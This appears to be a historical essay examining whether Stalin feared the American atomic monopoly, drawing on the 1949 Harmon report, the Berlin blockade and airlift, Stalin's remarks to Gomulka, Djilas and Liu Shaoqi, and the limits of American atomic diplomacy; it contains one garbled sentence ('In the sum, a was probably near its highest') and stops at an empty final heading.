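In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to a committee of two officers from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee completed its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), on 12 May 1949. The report examined the opening phase of the war plan TROJAN, in which American bombers would attack seventy Soviet cities in about thirty days.

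The committee expected the attacks to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. Up to 2.7 million people would die, and another 4 million would be casualties. Life would become very difficult for the rest of the 28 million inhabitants of the seventy cities. Oil refineries would suffer most, and high-grade aviation fuel would soon run short.

Harmon and his colleagues did not think the bombing would destroy Communism, seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the people, or make the Soviet Union surrender. They expected most Soviet citizens to take it as proof that their government had been right about the Americans, and to become more willing to fight. The estimated death toll was about a tenth of the country's toll in the war against Germany.

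The committee concluded that the bombing would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance rapidly into selected areas of Western Europe. It would weaken the army later, as fuel, spare parts and aircraft ran out. The Soviet Union could thus have taken Western Europe hostage after an atomic attack, but it might have had trouble holding it.

These conclusions rest on generous assumptions about the bombing. The committee had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target area, and it also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. General Curtis LeMay tested the crews soon after taking over Strategic Air Command in late 1948. In a simulated attack, no crew hit its target, and in half of 303 runs the error was greater than 10,100 feet. A real offensive in early 1949 would therefore probably have done less damage than the committee predicted,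 and interfered even less with a Soviet advance.

The committee's picture of the Soviet army was less reliable. For Soviet plans and supplies, it depended on an estimate by American intelligence officers who knew nothing of the timing, scale or likely effect of American atomic attacks. They had left the bomb out when calculating how fast the Red Army would move, and could add only that bombing would presumably affect its progress. Secrecy about the stockpile, which had also kept Truman from learning its size, prevented them from judging what it could do.

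In July 1949 the Joint Chiefs generally endorsed the committee's conclusions, but described the passages on Soviet morale as informed opinions on an abstruse and controversial subject. Neither they nor the committee took the findings as a reason to give up the atomic offensive. The committee called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending".

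The report comes from the last months of the monopoly, when the United States had well over a hundred bombs. If that many could not stop the Red Army's first advance, the handful it had in 1946 and 1947 could not have done so either.

### The Soviet plan for Germany

In 1989 a Soviet military journal published the war plans that the Soviet occupation forces in Germany had drawn up in 1946. The plans begin with an Allied attack. According to Isby, the forces in Germany were to act as a "blocking army", ready within five days to hold off the offensive while reinforcements came from the east. The forces in Germany were part of a forward group of 29 divisions in Germany, Austria and elsewhere.

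American and Soviet officers were both planning for an attack by the other side. The Americans planned to retreat and the Soviets planned to resist, even though most of the Western troops had gone home.

The plan does not prove that the Red Army was purely defensive, and Isby warns against reading it that way. Mikhail Gorbachev's government published it while promoting its own defensive military doctrine, and an example from Stalin's day was convenient. Soviet officers were also used to defending first and attacking afterwards. At Kursk in 1943 they let the Germans wear themselves out and then launched a major offensive. In the Far East in 1945 they turned a defensive force into an attacking one in three months.

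The plan bears on whether the Red Army could have seized Western Europe after an atomic attack. The Harmon committee used an estimate that Soviet armies would advance from the first day of the war and might overrun Western Europe by about the ninetieth. An army that first had to defend, mobilise and bring up reserves would have started later, and its reserves would have had to cross a country whose refineries and cities the Americans were bombing. This hardly mattered in 1946, because nine bombs could not have disrupted so large a mobilisation, but it might have mattered a good deal by 1949. In the sum, a was probably near its highest early in the monopoly and had fallen somewhat by the end.

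### Whether Europe was safe without a war

Few senior American officials expected Stalin to start a war on purpose. According to Avey, they worried more that either side would blunder into one. Stalin had given them some reason to doubt that he would start one deliberately by withdrawing his troops from Norway, Denmark and Czechoslovakia.

David Holloway, in a chapter that Leffler and Painter reprint in *Origins of the Cold War*, also finds no evidence that Stalin meant to invade Western Europe except in a major war. He sees no convincing evidence that the bomb deterred Stalin, since the Americans had too few bombs to prevent an occupation and Soviet leaders knew it. If Holloway is right, the Red Army would have moved west if the Americans attacked but not otherwise, which is what using Western Europe as a counter-hostage required.

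Moscow may also have left Western Europe alone because it hoped Communists would take power there without an invasion. George Kennan, then the American ambassador in Moscow, discussed the period in *Foreign Service Dispatch 116* (1952). In his view, Soviet leaders had thought it implausible that Western Europe would ever recover its strength. Its people were exhausted, and years of Nazi rule had weakened the institutions that stood in the way of a Communist minority. But this hope would also have reduced Western Europe's value as a hostage, because the Americans might then have lost it even without a war.

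### Did Stalin intend it?

The idea that the threat to Western Europe was a safeguard against the bomb is almost as old as the American monopoly. Deutscher (1949), a Polish-born journalist and former Communist, wrote that the Red Army in Germany could threaten Western Europe with prompt occupation, and that Moscow considered this "an indispensable safeguard against American attack". He did not use the word "hostage" in that passage. In 1991 Isby wrote, without explaining the phrase, that Stalin had kept enough forces "to effectively hold Europe hostage". Nobody has established who used the word first, but Deutscher is at least an early source for the idea, and he presented it as Soviet thinking. He was writing in the West without access to Soviet records, so his statement is an intelligent inference and does not prove what Stalin thought.

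There are reasons to believe him. Stalin used troops to frighten neighbouring countries. Isby lists large exercises near the borders of Turkey in March 1946, Iran in August 1947, Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and Yugoslavia in August 1948, several of them during political crises. Having used his army this way, Stalin almost certainly noticed that it also worried the French and British governments.

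Stalin also refused to change his army's purpose because of the American bomb. According to Isby, he more or less ordered his officers not to treat the bomb as offsetting any Soviet military strength. The order would have made sense if he was counting on the army to counter the bomb, but also if he was a vain commander who did not want his wartime methods called obsolete.

The timing of the cuts counts against Deutscher's argument. If Stalin was relying on the threat to Western Europe in place of an atomic bomb, he should have kept his army in Germany as strong as he could until he had one. Instead, he cut nearly three quarters of the army's divisions during the American monopoly, and Holloway finds no sign of a build-up in 1947 or 1948. The major build-up came in 1949 and 1950, when the Soviet Union was about to test a bomb or had just done so.

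Stalin may have had no choice about the cuts to the Red Army, because the country needed workers to rebuild it. He may also have thought, correctly, that thirty or forty divisions would frighten Western Europe as much as sixty. But these explanations show only that the cuts are compatible with a hostage policy, and the cuts would fit equally well with the absence of one.

Stalin's own words also fail to show that he was relying on the capture of Western Europe. Holloway quotes a message that Stalin sent to his envoy with the Chinese Communists in the spring or summer of 1949. In it Stalin dismissed the atomic bomb and wrote that the Americans were less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel them. He was writing privately to an ally and had every reason to mention capturing Western Europe if he was relying on it, but he wrote only about defence.

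The Soviet Union had other uses for an army in Central Europe. The army kept friendly governments in power in Poland, Hungary and Romania, and gave Stalin a say in the future of Germany. It also stood in the path of any new invasion from the west, which no Soviet leader could rule out after 1941. Stalin would very likely have kept thirty divisions there even if atomic weapons had not existed.

Western planners, by contrast, wrote about the danger to Europe in detail. They counted Soviet divisions, often overestimating their number, estimated how many weeks the Red Army would need to reach the Atlantic, and planned their own retreat. Churchill had feared such an advance in 1945, before Hiroshima. The planners' papers describe how they expected a war to go, but do not show that fear for Europe ever stopped anyone in Washington from making an atomic threat.

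Western Europe could serve as a hostage that restrained the United States even if Stalin never meant it to, as long as the Americans believed the region was in danger. This is probably what happened for most of the atomic monopoly. Stalin kept an army in Germany for other reasons, and the Americans worked out the threat it posed.

The case that Stalin deliberately used the Red Army as leverage is stronger from 1949 onward. Isby reports that two armies in Germany, which Stalin had run down after the war, returned to full strength as relations with the West worsened. Stalin reinforced his troops in Germany and his allies' armies while, as Nikita Khrushchev later recalled, he still had no aircraft that could carry a bomb to America. Holloway notes that these measures made the Soviet Union better able to attack Western Europe in the short term, whereas the new bombers and warships would take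 years. By then Stalin had seen the Western powers stay in Berlin and knew the United States had committed itself to defending Western Europe.

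## Private fear, caution and the Berlin blockade

Stalin wanted Western governments to believe that the bomb did not worry him, so his remarks to them are poor evidence of whether it did. His private remarks to other communists are better evidence, as are the orders he gave when a clash with the United States was possible. He may have been calm because he thought the bomb overrated, or he may have been badly frightened and hidden it well. He may also have expected no war for years but feared what the Americans could do later with many more bombs.

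### What Stalin told other communists

On 14 November 1945, six weeks after the London conference collapsed, Stalin received Wladyslaw Gomulka, the leader of the Polish communists. *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin* (Gomulka, 1945) records that Stalin was certain there would be no war. Stalin said that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars, and that Western soldiers would not fight because agitation for peace had disarmed them. He claimed that British and American agents were spreading rumours of war to make the Soviet Union yield over Japan, the Balkans and reparations. He left open whether the West might want another war in thirty years or so.

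Nobody took minutes of Stalin's meeting with Gomulka. Werblan, Paczkowski and Persak note in *New Evidence on Poland in the Early Cold War* that Gomulka wrote down only Stalin's side of the conversation. They also found that Stalin described the meeting in a letter to his closest colleagues that day. The letter is a brief list of questions and answers, so it confirms that the two men met, but the wording of the remark about bombs depends on Gomulka's notes.

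No Western listener was present, but Stalin still had a reason to sound confident. He spent much of the conversation telling the Poles to be bolder, and he could hardly have done that while admitting that he was afraid of the bomb. He complained that they behaved as though they were on trial and worried too much about upsetting their coalition partners.

Stalin's colleagues gave foreign allies the same message. On 4 September 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, the party's chief ideologist, told the Bulgarian leader Georgi Dimitrov that Stalin ruled out a war in the near future and was "absolutely tranquil". According to Dimitrov's diary, quoted in *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat*, Zhdanov dismissed the Western threat of war as blackmail. Stalin's answers to Alexander Werth appeared less than three weeks later.

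In January 1948 Stalin told Milovan Djilas, a senior Yugoslav communist, what he thought of the bomb. "That is a powerful thing, pow-er-ful!" he said, with an expression that Djilas remembered as full of admiration. David Holloway quotes the remark in the chapter that Leffler and Painter reprint. The remark is consistent with what Stalin had told Gomulka, since a powerful weapon may still be unable to decide a war, but it is hard to believe that a man who said this thought the bomb frightened only people with weak nerves. Stalin was also annoyed with the Yugoslavs that month because they had promised troops to Albania without asking him. He had warned them that the British and Americans might use this as a pretext to intervene, so it suited him to remind them how strong the other side was.

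In the spring of 1949 Ivan Kovalev, Stalin's envoy to the Chinese communists, sent Stalin what seemed to be American plans for a third world war. The plans called for a sudden atomic attack on more than a hundred targets in Manchuria and the Soviet Far East, after which an American army of three million would land in China. Kovalev doubted the plans, which were probably a forgery. When he sent more such reports, Stalin replied that the Soviet Union was ready to repel an attack. He wrote that the Americans were trying to frighten the Soviet Union with the bomb, "but we are not afraid of it". He conceded that abnormal people might start a war anyway, citing Forrestal, the former secretary of defense, who had recently killed himself.

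That summer Liu Shaoqi, one of the Chinese Communist Party's leaders, led a delegation to Moscow. Stalin told him that the Soviet Union was now strong enough not to fear American nuclear blackmail. The Soviets also showed Liu a film of what they said was a Soviet atomic test. Liu was back in Beijing on 14 August, two weeks before the first real test, so the Soviets were bluffing an ally about their weapons.

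During the same visit Stalin refused to give the Chinese air and naval support for an attack on Taiwan. He said that the war had devastated the Soviet Union and that a collision with American forces could start a new world war. He added that the Russian people might dismiss their leaders for such thoughtlessness. Kovalev considered this demagogy, and nobody in Moscow could dismiss Stalin. Holloway sees some real fear in the remark, because the Soviet state had come close to collapse in 1941 and 1942.

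Stalin made his most alarming statements about the bomb to his own scientists. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, he told them that "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world." He said that the balance had been broken and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. Here too he wanted something from his listeners, in this case the bomb itself.

| When | Listener | What Stalin said | What he probably wanted |
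|---|---|---|---|
| After Hiroshima | Soviet scientists | A Soviet bomb will remove a great danger | A bomb, quickly |
| November 1945 | Gomulka | Armies decide wars, not atomic bombs | Bolder Polish communists |
| January 1948 | Djilas | The bomb is very powerful | More caution from the Yugoslavs |
| Mid-1949 | Kovalev | We are not afraid of the bomb | Calm among his allies in China |
| Summer 1949 | Liu, on Soviet strength | American nuclear blackmail does not frighten us | Chinese respect |
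| Summer 1949 | Liu, on Taiwan | A clash with American forces could start a world war | Chinese patience |

Stalin's remarks about the bomb are not a safe guide to what he thought of it, because he played up the danger when he wanted effort or caution and played it down when he wanted courage.

He was more consistent about when a war might come. He told Gomulka it would be thirty years or so, and told Liu that the West would need at least twenty years to prepare. On 27 September 1945 he told a Kremlin meeting on naval shipbuilding that the navy's role should be defensive for the next ten to fifteen years, and that he preferred submarines and heavy cruisers to aircraft carriers. *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat* infers that he thought he could avoid a war for that long. This goes a little beyond a remark about ships, but Stalin had reason to be candid at this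 meeting, since he had no foreigner to impress and was deciding how to spend a great deal of money.

### Bombs, landings and air defence

On 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima, Stalin discussed the bomb with Ambassador Harriman. The American record, in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, shows him perfectly relaxed. He thought the bomb might give the Japanese a pretext to change their government and surrender. He volunteered that Soviet scientists had also tried and failed to make one, and remarked that it must have been very expensive.

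Twelve days later he ordered the crash programme. Its officials called it Project Number One, and it had priority for Soviet industrial resources. According to Radchenko, thousands of labour-camp prisoners worked in its mines and on its building sites, and hundreds of geological parties searched for uranium from Siberia to North Korea. Captured German scientists joined the work, and the best people received cash and privileges.

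This spending is hard to explain if Stalin did not care about the bomb, but it does not show that he feared an attack soon, since a programme that would take years to produce a weapon could not protect Moscow in 1946. If Stalin had wanted a bomb mainly for status, as Radchenko argues, he would have had less reason to tell Kurchatov that a crude one would be enough. He seems to have been in a hurry to end the American monopoly for practical reasons as well.

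During the same week, Stalin was deciding whether to invade Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. The Soviets planned to land two regiments at five in the morning on 24 August, followed by two infantry divisions to occupy the northern half. On 16 August Stalin asked Truman to agree to a Soviet occupation zone there. Truman refused on 18 August, and Stalin cancelled the landing on 22 August. A few days later the Soviet command forbade any ship or aircraft to go near Hokkaido, to avoid conflicts and misunderstandings with the Allies.

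Radchenko disagrees with the obvious explanation, that Hiroshima had frightened Stalin out of taking Hokkaido. He argues that the island had not been part of Stalin's bargain with Roosevelt at Yalta in February 1945, and that taking it might have put at risk the territory Stalin had been promised at Yalta, especially as Truman had just asked for an air base in the Kuril Islands. Radchenko also points out that Molotov was as stubborn as ever in London a few weeks later.

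The comparison with London is less persuasive than the argument about Yalta. Molotov's refusals in London could ruin a conference, but a landing on Hokkaido could have led to shooting between Soviet and American troops, and Stalin might have feared only the shooting. He could also have feared American power in general, since the United States had an enormous navy in the Pacific as well as the bomb.

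Stalin was similarly careful in Iran and Turkey in 1946. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed departure date of 2 March but had left by May, and they did not return when Iran later went back on an oil agreement. In August Moscow demanded changes to the treaty governing the Turkish Straits, then dropped the demand when Turkey refused with American and British support. Holloway finds that atomic diplomacy played no part in the withdrawal from Iran. Stalin could evidently be cautious without an atomic threat, so his caution elsewhere does not prove that he feared the bomb.

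Air defence is more direct evidence, because its purpose was to stop bombers. Soviet military plans from late 1946 and early 1947 already included repelling an air attack that might be atomic. But Stalin did not make air defence a separate service until 1948, the year his armed forces also issued their first instruction on the atomic bomb. On 30 June 1948, six days into the Berlin blockade, the Politburo (the party's ruling committee) approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly to protect Moscow. Gobarev thinks the Politburo feared that the crisis would lead to an atomic attack, while Holloway thinks it was more probably reacting to the general direction of American military policy.

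The Soviet government had shown its concern even before the blockade. *Newsweek* had published remarks by General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, about plans to attack Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other Soviet cities with atomic bombs. On 9 June the Soviet embassy in Washington formally protested.

### Why Stalin blockaded Berlin

Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, but American, British and French troops occupied the western half of the city. In early 1948 the three Western governments agreed to set up a West German state in their zones. On 18 June they announced a new currency for it. Soviet forces stopped road traffic to Berlin the next day, and on 24 June they cut the railways and waterways too, blaming technical difficulties.

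Stalin hoped the blockade would stop the creation of a West German state or, failing that, force the Western powers out of Berlin. It is the best test of how he behaved under the monopoly, because he chose to start it. Avey calls that choice puzzling, since the Soviet bomb was well on its way. If Stalin had been terrified of American bombs, he could have waited until he had his own, fourteen months later.

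But by then the West German state would have existed. Stalin had feared a German revival since the war, and now the Americans were helping to organise one. The historians Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, whom Avey quotes, conclude that accepting this defeat seemed worse to Stalin than risking a confrontation with the only country that had the bomb. His decision shows that fear of the bomb did not paralyse him, but he may still have been afraid, because people take risks that frighten them when the alternative looks worse.

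The blockade also let Stalin keep the risk small. Soviet officials had been interfering with traffic to Berlin since the spring, so he had some idea of how the Americans would react. As the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke observed, he could end the blockade at any moment by saying that the technical difficulties cited as its cause had been fixed. The Western powers would have had to fire the first shots to reopen the roads by force.

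Andrei Gromyko, then deputy foreign minister, thought Stalin had been certain that the blockade would not lead to nuclear war. Many years later, Henry Kissinger, a former American secretary of state, asked him why Stalin had taken such a risk. Gromyko answered that Stalin reckoned the American government "was not run by frivolous people" who would start a nuclear war over Berlin. He admitted that nobody had asked Stalin directly, so his explanation is an informed guess. If he was right, Stalin was calm more because of how he judged the Americans than because he thought little of their weapon.

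### The airlift

The Western powers began to supply their half of the city by air. Stalin had far more troops around Berlin than they did, and he could have stopped the airlift by having his fighters shoot down the transport planes or, less violently, by putting up barrage balloons in the air corridors or jamming the Western radar. He did none of this. Soviet officers even kept working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the flights that were defeating the blockade.

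Soviet pilots and gunners did harass the airlift a little. They shone searchlights at airlift pilots at night and gave warnings of gunnery practice, most of which came to nothing. In early September the Soviet commander announced air manoeuvres extending into the corridors, but these did not interfere with the flights. General William Tunner, who ran the airlift, called most of the Soviet actions "silly and childish stunts". A Soviet aircraft had collided with a British transport on 5 April, before the blockade began. No other such collision occurred during the crisis.

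The blockade on the ground was incomplete too. American intelligence officers reported in October 1948 that West Berlin still met the vast majority of its needs through trade with the East. Avey sees this as restraint, because a complete blockade would probably have defeated the airlift and might have led the Americans to use force. He concedes that the Soviets also had economic reasons to allow the trade, and that they could not have sealed off the city entirely.

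Stalin's restraint in the summer of 1948 is weaker evidence of fear than it looks. Officials on both sides doubted that aircraft could supply a city of Berlin's size. Stalin expected the airlift to fail, so he had little reason to risk a war to stop it. On 2 August he wore his generalissimo's uniform to receive the three Western ambassadors and was affable. According to the Soviet record, he remarked that it might be better to have one Western zone than three. The American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, reported after one meeting that Stalin and Molotov were "literally dripping with sweet reasonableness".

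By winter the airlift was clearly working, and Stalin accepted defeat rather than stop it. In January 1949 he hinted in an interview that he might settle, and on 5 May the four powers agreed to end the blockade. His acceptance of defeat is better evidence that he wanted to avoid war than anything he did in the first weeks. Soviet forces in Germany made no serious preparations for a wider campaign at any point in the crisis.

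Avey attributes some of this caution to the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders discussing a possible atomic attack when they made their decisions about Berlin. He relies on what they said about the bomb at other times and on how well their conduct fits a fear of it. Fear of another long war, this time against the United States, would also explain that conduct.

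### The B-29s

On 15 July 1948 the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. Officially they were on a routine training exercise, but the Truman administration encouraged newspapers to report, wrongly, that the planes could carry atomic bombs. According to the historian Avi Shlaim, whom Holloway quotes, the vaguely conceived purpose was to deter the Soviets from escalating in response to the airlift.

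The Soviets did not escalate, but Holloway thinks it is impossible to be certain that the deployment of bombers to Britain was the reason. The Soviet press did not mention the bombers. Soviet leaders already knew about the atomic monopoly and had protested about General Kenney's plans only a month earlier. The bomb was an important part of American power, and Stalin may simply have feared war with the United States whether or not any bombers were in Britain.

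No evidence has come to light that Stalin meant to attack the airlift and then decided not to, so the B-29s cannot be shown to have changed his mind. Soviet forces had left the airlift alone for three weeks before the announcement of the B-29 deployment, and they continued to do so afterwards. Avey argues that Stalin learned nothing new from the bombers, since he already expected the Americans to use atomic bombs if there was a war.

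It may not matter whether Stalin knew that the bombers could not carry atomic weapons, because, as Holloway points out, the Americans could have replaced them with aircraft that could. Stalin may also have known from Maclean that the Western governments were anxious to avoid war. He could therefore have recognized that the bombers were an empty threat while still understanding that the American atomic threat was real.

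### How much of the calm was real

Radchenko makes the best case that Stalin was really calm, and most of the evidence comes from the first years of the monopoly. Stalin told Gomulka that there would be no war, planned for a defensive navy, let Zhdanov describe him as tranquil, and kept cutting the army until 1948. If he had expected an atomic attack soon, he would hardly have sent millions of soldiers home or waited three years to make air defence a separate service. But he must have thought the bomb important, because he gave Project Number One first claim on the resources of a ruined economy.

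The case that Stalin was afraid but hid it well depends heavily on later testimony. Gromyko recalled that the General Staff "had their heads in their hands" over the bomb, because they thought the Americans could attack the main Soviet cities once they had ten or fifteen bombs. The Americans reached that number between mid-1946 and mid-1947, when Stalin was still demobilising, so the generals may have been more nervous than he was.

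Khrushchev, who eventually succeeded Stalin, wrote that Stalin was afraid the capitalist countries would attack, "most of all, America". Khrushchev was close enough to Stalin to know, but he was describing a time when Stalin already had a few bombs of his own. Khrushchev had moved from Kiev to Moscow only in December 1949, after the American monopoly ended. In American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby likewise dates Stalin's extreme worry about war to 1949 and 1950. She traces it to the summer of 1941, when the Germans nearly destroyed his regime.

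The signs of fear continued into the 1950s. In 1950 Stalin worried that even a few atomic bombs could destroy Moscow, and the Politburo ordered a defence line in the Arctic. In December 1951 he told Malenkov, one of his closest colleagues, that the Soviet delegation at the United Nations could concede everything else in return for a ban on atomic weapons.

The most convincing reading is that Stalin was calm about the near term but afraid of the longer term, and grew more afraid as it approached. According to Holloway, he expected another world war about twenty years after the last, with Germany and Japan strong again, and the bomb did not change this expectation. It did mean that the Soviet Union would be in great danger if it entered that war without a bomb of its own. Stalin could therefore sincerely tell Gomulka that there would be no war, while driving his scientists as hard as he could.

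This reading fits nearly everything Stalin said and did, which also makes it hard to disprove. A document from 1946 or 1947 showing that he expected an American attack within months would seriously weaken it. The reading also does not prove that he foresaw his later fear. He may have been fairly calm in 1946 and become frightened in 1949 because the American stockpile had grown and the Western powers had formed an alliance.

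Stalin's calm about the near term also depended on his own caution. He thought the Americans would not start a war without a good reason, and he took care not to give them one. Molotov later said that when pressuring the capitalist countries "you have to know the limits", and that Stalin kept strictly within them. Stalin was confident that he could judge those limits, but he misjudged them in Korea.

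### Should we fear this?

Weathersby's *Should We Fear This?* (2002) uses Russian documents to trace what Stalin said about war with America after the first Soviet atomic test. When the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, had asked permission to invade South Korea in March 1949, Stalin refused, partly because he thought the Americans would intervene. He agreed in April 1950, telling Kim that the Americans had let the communists win in China and were now even less inclined to interfere because the Soviet Union had the bomb. Stalin therefore expected his few bombs to make the Americans hesitate, although he had spent four years insisting that theirs had no such effect on him.

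Stalin still would not send Soviet troops, and he told Kim to rely on the Chinese if he needed help. After the Americans intervened, Stalin telegraphed his ambassador on 1 July to ask whether the American air raids had frightened the Korean leaders or whether they were still holding firm.

By October the North Korean army was close to collapse, and Stalin urged Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, to send troops. Mao was reluctant because he thought this might bring China and then the Soviet Union into a world war. Stalin conceded that it might. "Should we fear this?" he wrote. "In my opinion, we should not," because together the two countries would be stronger than the United States and Britain. He added that if war was inevitable, it was better to fight now than in a few years, when Japan would have rearmed as an American ally.

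The letter contains Stalin's boldest words about war with America. Weathersby reads them as bravado, meant to push Mao into a step that Stalin did not expect to cause a world war. But Stalin probably believed his argument that it was better to fight now because the future looked worse. He had been worrying about a revived Germany and Japan since 1945.

He then acted much less boldly. When the Chinese still seemed unwilling to fight, he told Kim on 13 October that further resistance was hopeless and that the North Koreans should prepare to evacuate the country. The Chinese changed their minds the next day, and Stalin cancelled the evacuation. He sent China aircraft and tanks, but only for training, and ordered the Soviet crews to wear Chinese uniforms. By November he was letting Soviet fighters protect Chinese bases and the bridges on the Korean border. He forbade them to chase American planes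 over enemy territory, in case the Americans captured a pilot and discovered that the Soviet Union was in the war.

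## What the posture achieved and what it cost

In its four years as the only atomic power, the United States gained very little from the Soviet Union. Bulgaria postponed an election in August 1945. At the Moscow meeting in December, Stalin agreed that two opposition politicians should join each of the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, and he accepted a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Romanian ministers had hardly any influence, the Bulgarian ones never took office, and the commission never controlled anything. Communists governed both countries by the time the monopoly ended.

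The American monopoly may have restrained Stalin even though it won little from him. He called off a landing on Hokkaido, withdrew his troops from Iran and let the Berlin airlift continue. If American bombs were the reason, he should have grown bolder once he had his own. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (1950) reported no apparent change in Soviet policy since the Soviet test, though the intelligence staffs of the State Department and all three armed services dissented from the paper on various grounds. But that spring Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would make the Americans hesitate. The monopoly therefore probably deterred him somewhat, although it failed as a means of forcing concessions from him.

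### Wolfers's explanation

In February 1946, only five months after the London conference, the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers tried to explain the poor results. He did so in a chapter on Soviet-American relations for a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues. One surviving copy carries a note asking readers to return it to General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff.

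Wolfers argued that an atomic threat would have carried little force in the disputes of the day, because they concerned distant regions of secondary interest to the American public. The United States would not drop atomic bombs on Russia over democracy in Eastern Europe, he wrote, and the Soviet leaders knew it. In November 1945 both Bevin and Byrnes had publicly denied using the bomb to get their way in negotiations. Their restraint might deserve praise, but Wolfers thought they were giving up very little.

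He also thought atomic pressure did harm, because it would make the Soviets resentful and provoke them to resist harder. Even a suspicion that Western statesmen were counting on the bomb might hurt Soviet pride and have the same effect.

These two claims are harder to reconcile than they seem, because a threat that nobody believes should not provoke much resistance. But Stalin could have been sure that the United States would not use the bomb in a dispute over Bulgaria and still have worried that any concession there would look like a response to it. Holloway, who had Soviet sources, later attributed much the same reasoning to him. The claim about credibility is safer, because Stalin had other reasons to be stubborn over Romania and Bulgaria, and Wolfers could see that he was stubborn but not why.

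Wolfers also considered whether the United States could use the monopoly to force the Soviet Union into a world government before the Soviets had a bomb, as some idealists wanted. He replied that Moscow might join under threat but would never let foreign troops or officials control its territory and resources. It could then keep building a bomb inside the new federation, and the Americans would have to keep threatening it forever. Conquering the Soviet Union would mean occupying it, which he thought only a fascist government would want to train its people to do.

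He also did not think the Americans could trade their advantage for concessions. Everyone expected the monopoly to end soon, so the Soviets had no reason to promise anything lasting in return for ending it early. Seven months later, Stalin publicly told Alexander Werth that the monopoly could not last long.

### Five possible reasons

Stalin's show of indifference is one possible reason why the atomic monopoly gained the United States so little, and there are at least four other possible explanations. Each implies evidence that historians could look for.

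| Possible reason | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Soviet indifference discouraged the Americans | American officials considered stronger threats and dropped them because Stalin seemed unafraid |
| The Americans made no clear threat | Stalin would have given way to a clear one |
| The disputes mattered more to Moscow than to Washington | The Americans did better where they cared more |
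| American leaders and voters would not have used the bomb | Truman was unwilling in private, and Stalin had some reason to think so |
| The bombs were too few | American leverage grew with the stockpile |

The Americans made no clear threat. If they held back because Stalin looked immovable, his posture succeeded in preventing one. The best evidence for this would be a document in which one American official proposes an ultimatum and another replies that it would not frighten Stalin. Historians have been searching the American files for evidence of atomic diplomacy since the 1960s, but nobody seems to have found such a document.

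Byrnes's change of approach is the nearest thing to such evidence. He went to London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would help him, and went to Moscow in December with a plan for international control. He may have changed his approach because he had found that Molotov could not be intimidated. But between the two meetings Truman had agreed with the British and Canadian prime ministers to take atomic energy to the United Nations, so Byrnes would have had a new policy to carry out in any case.

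The Americans did better where they cared more. They kept the Soviets out of the occupation of Japan and stayed in Berlin, but got almost nothing in Romania. This may show only that it is easier to keep a place than to take one, since the Americans already had troops in Japan and Berlin, and the Red Army was in Romania. Northern Iran is a more useful case because Soviet troops held it and left. Stalin could evidently retreat from a place he cared less about, without any atomic threat and without giving up his show of calm. His firmness in Romania probably had more to do with how much he valued it than with a rule against yielding to the bomb.

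The evidence about Truman is even stronger. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025), a historian of nuclear secrecy, quotes Truman telling the Atomic Energy Commission in the spring of 1948, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." At a meeting on 21 July, a month into the Berlin blockade, Forrestal asked for military custody of the bombs. Truman said that "this isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Truman rejected Forrestal's request two days later.

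These quotations come from the diary of David Lilienthal, who had a motive to remember Truman's doubts because his civilian commission would have lost custody of the bombs if Forrestal had won. But Truman's decision fits the diary, and so does the lack of any official policy on using the bomb. In May 1948 Royall had to ask the National Security Council whether the government intended to use atomic weapons in a war.

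Stalin had no access to Lilienthal's diary, and American officials did not want him to guess what was in it. NSC 30, the paper that answered Royall, warned that the Soviets might become more aggressive if they had the slightest reason to doubt that the Americans would use the bomb. While Stalin hid his fear, the Americans hid their reluctance. According to Gromyko, Stalin judged that the Americans were reluctant to start an atomic war over Berlin. He may have been right, but Truman told his generals that September that he would use the bomb if he had to.

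The shortage of bombs is the weakest explanation for why the monopoly won the Americans so little in Eastern Europe. The stockpile grew from nine bombs in mid-1946 to 170 three years later, yet they won no more concessions there with the larger number. Truman did not learn the size of the stockpile until April 1947, so it cannot have restrained him before then, and Soviet intelligence had figures that overstated it.

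An invented example shows how little the posture could have mattered if these rival explanations are right. Suppose the chance of an explicit atomic threat over Romania was 5 per cent and, as in the earlier bargaining model, a frightened government yields to 80 per cent of threats and a steady one to 10 per cent. The Americans then have a 4 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.8) of getting their concession from a frightened Soviet Union and a 0.5 per cent chance from a steady one. Steadiness makes almost no difference because the threat was so unlikely anyway.

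But suppose signs of Soviet fear would have tempted Washington into a threat 40 per cent of the time, and a frightened Soviet Union would have given in to 80 per cent of threats. The chance of a concession would then have been 32 per cent, and a show of calm that kept the chance of a threat at 5 per cent would have been very valuable. What the posture achieved therefore depends on what the Americans would have done if Stalin had looked afraid. Truman's private remarks suggest that a threat was unlikely, while Byrnes's hopes in September 1945 suggest that it was more likely. Byrnes needed Truman's consent to make a serious threat, so the lower likelihood seems nearer the truth.

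### What historians have made of it

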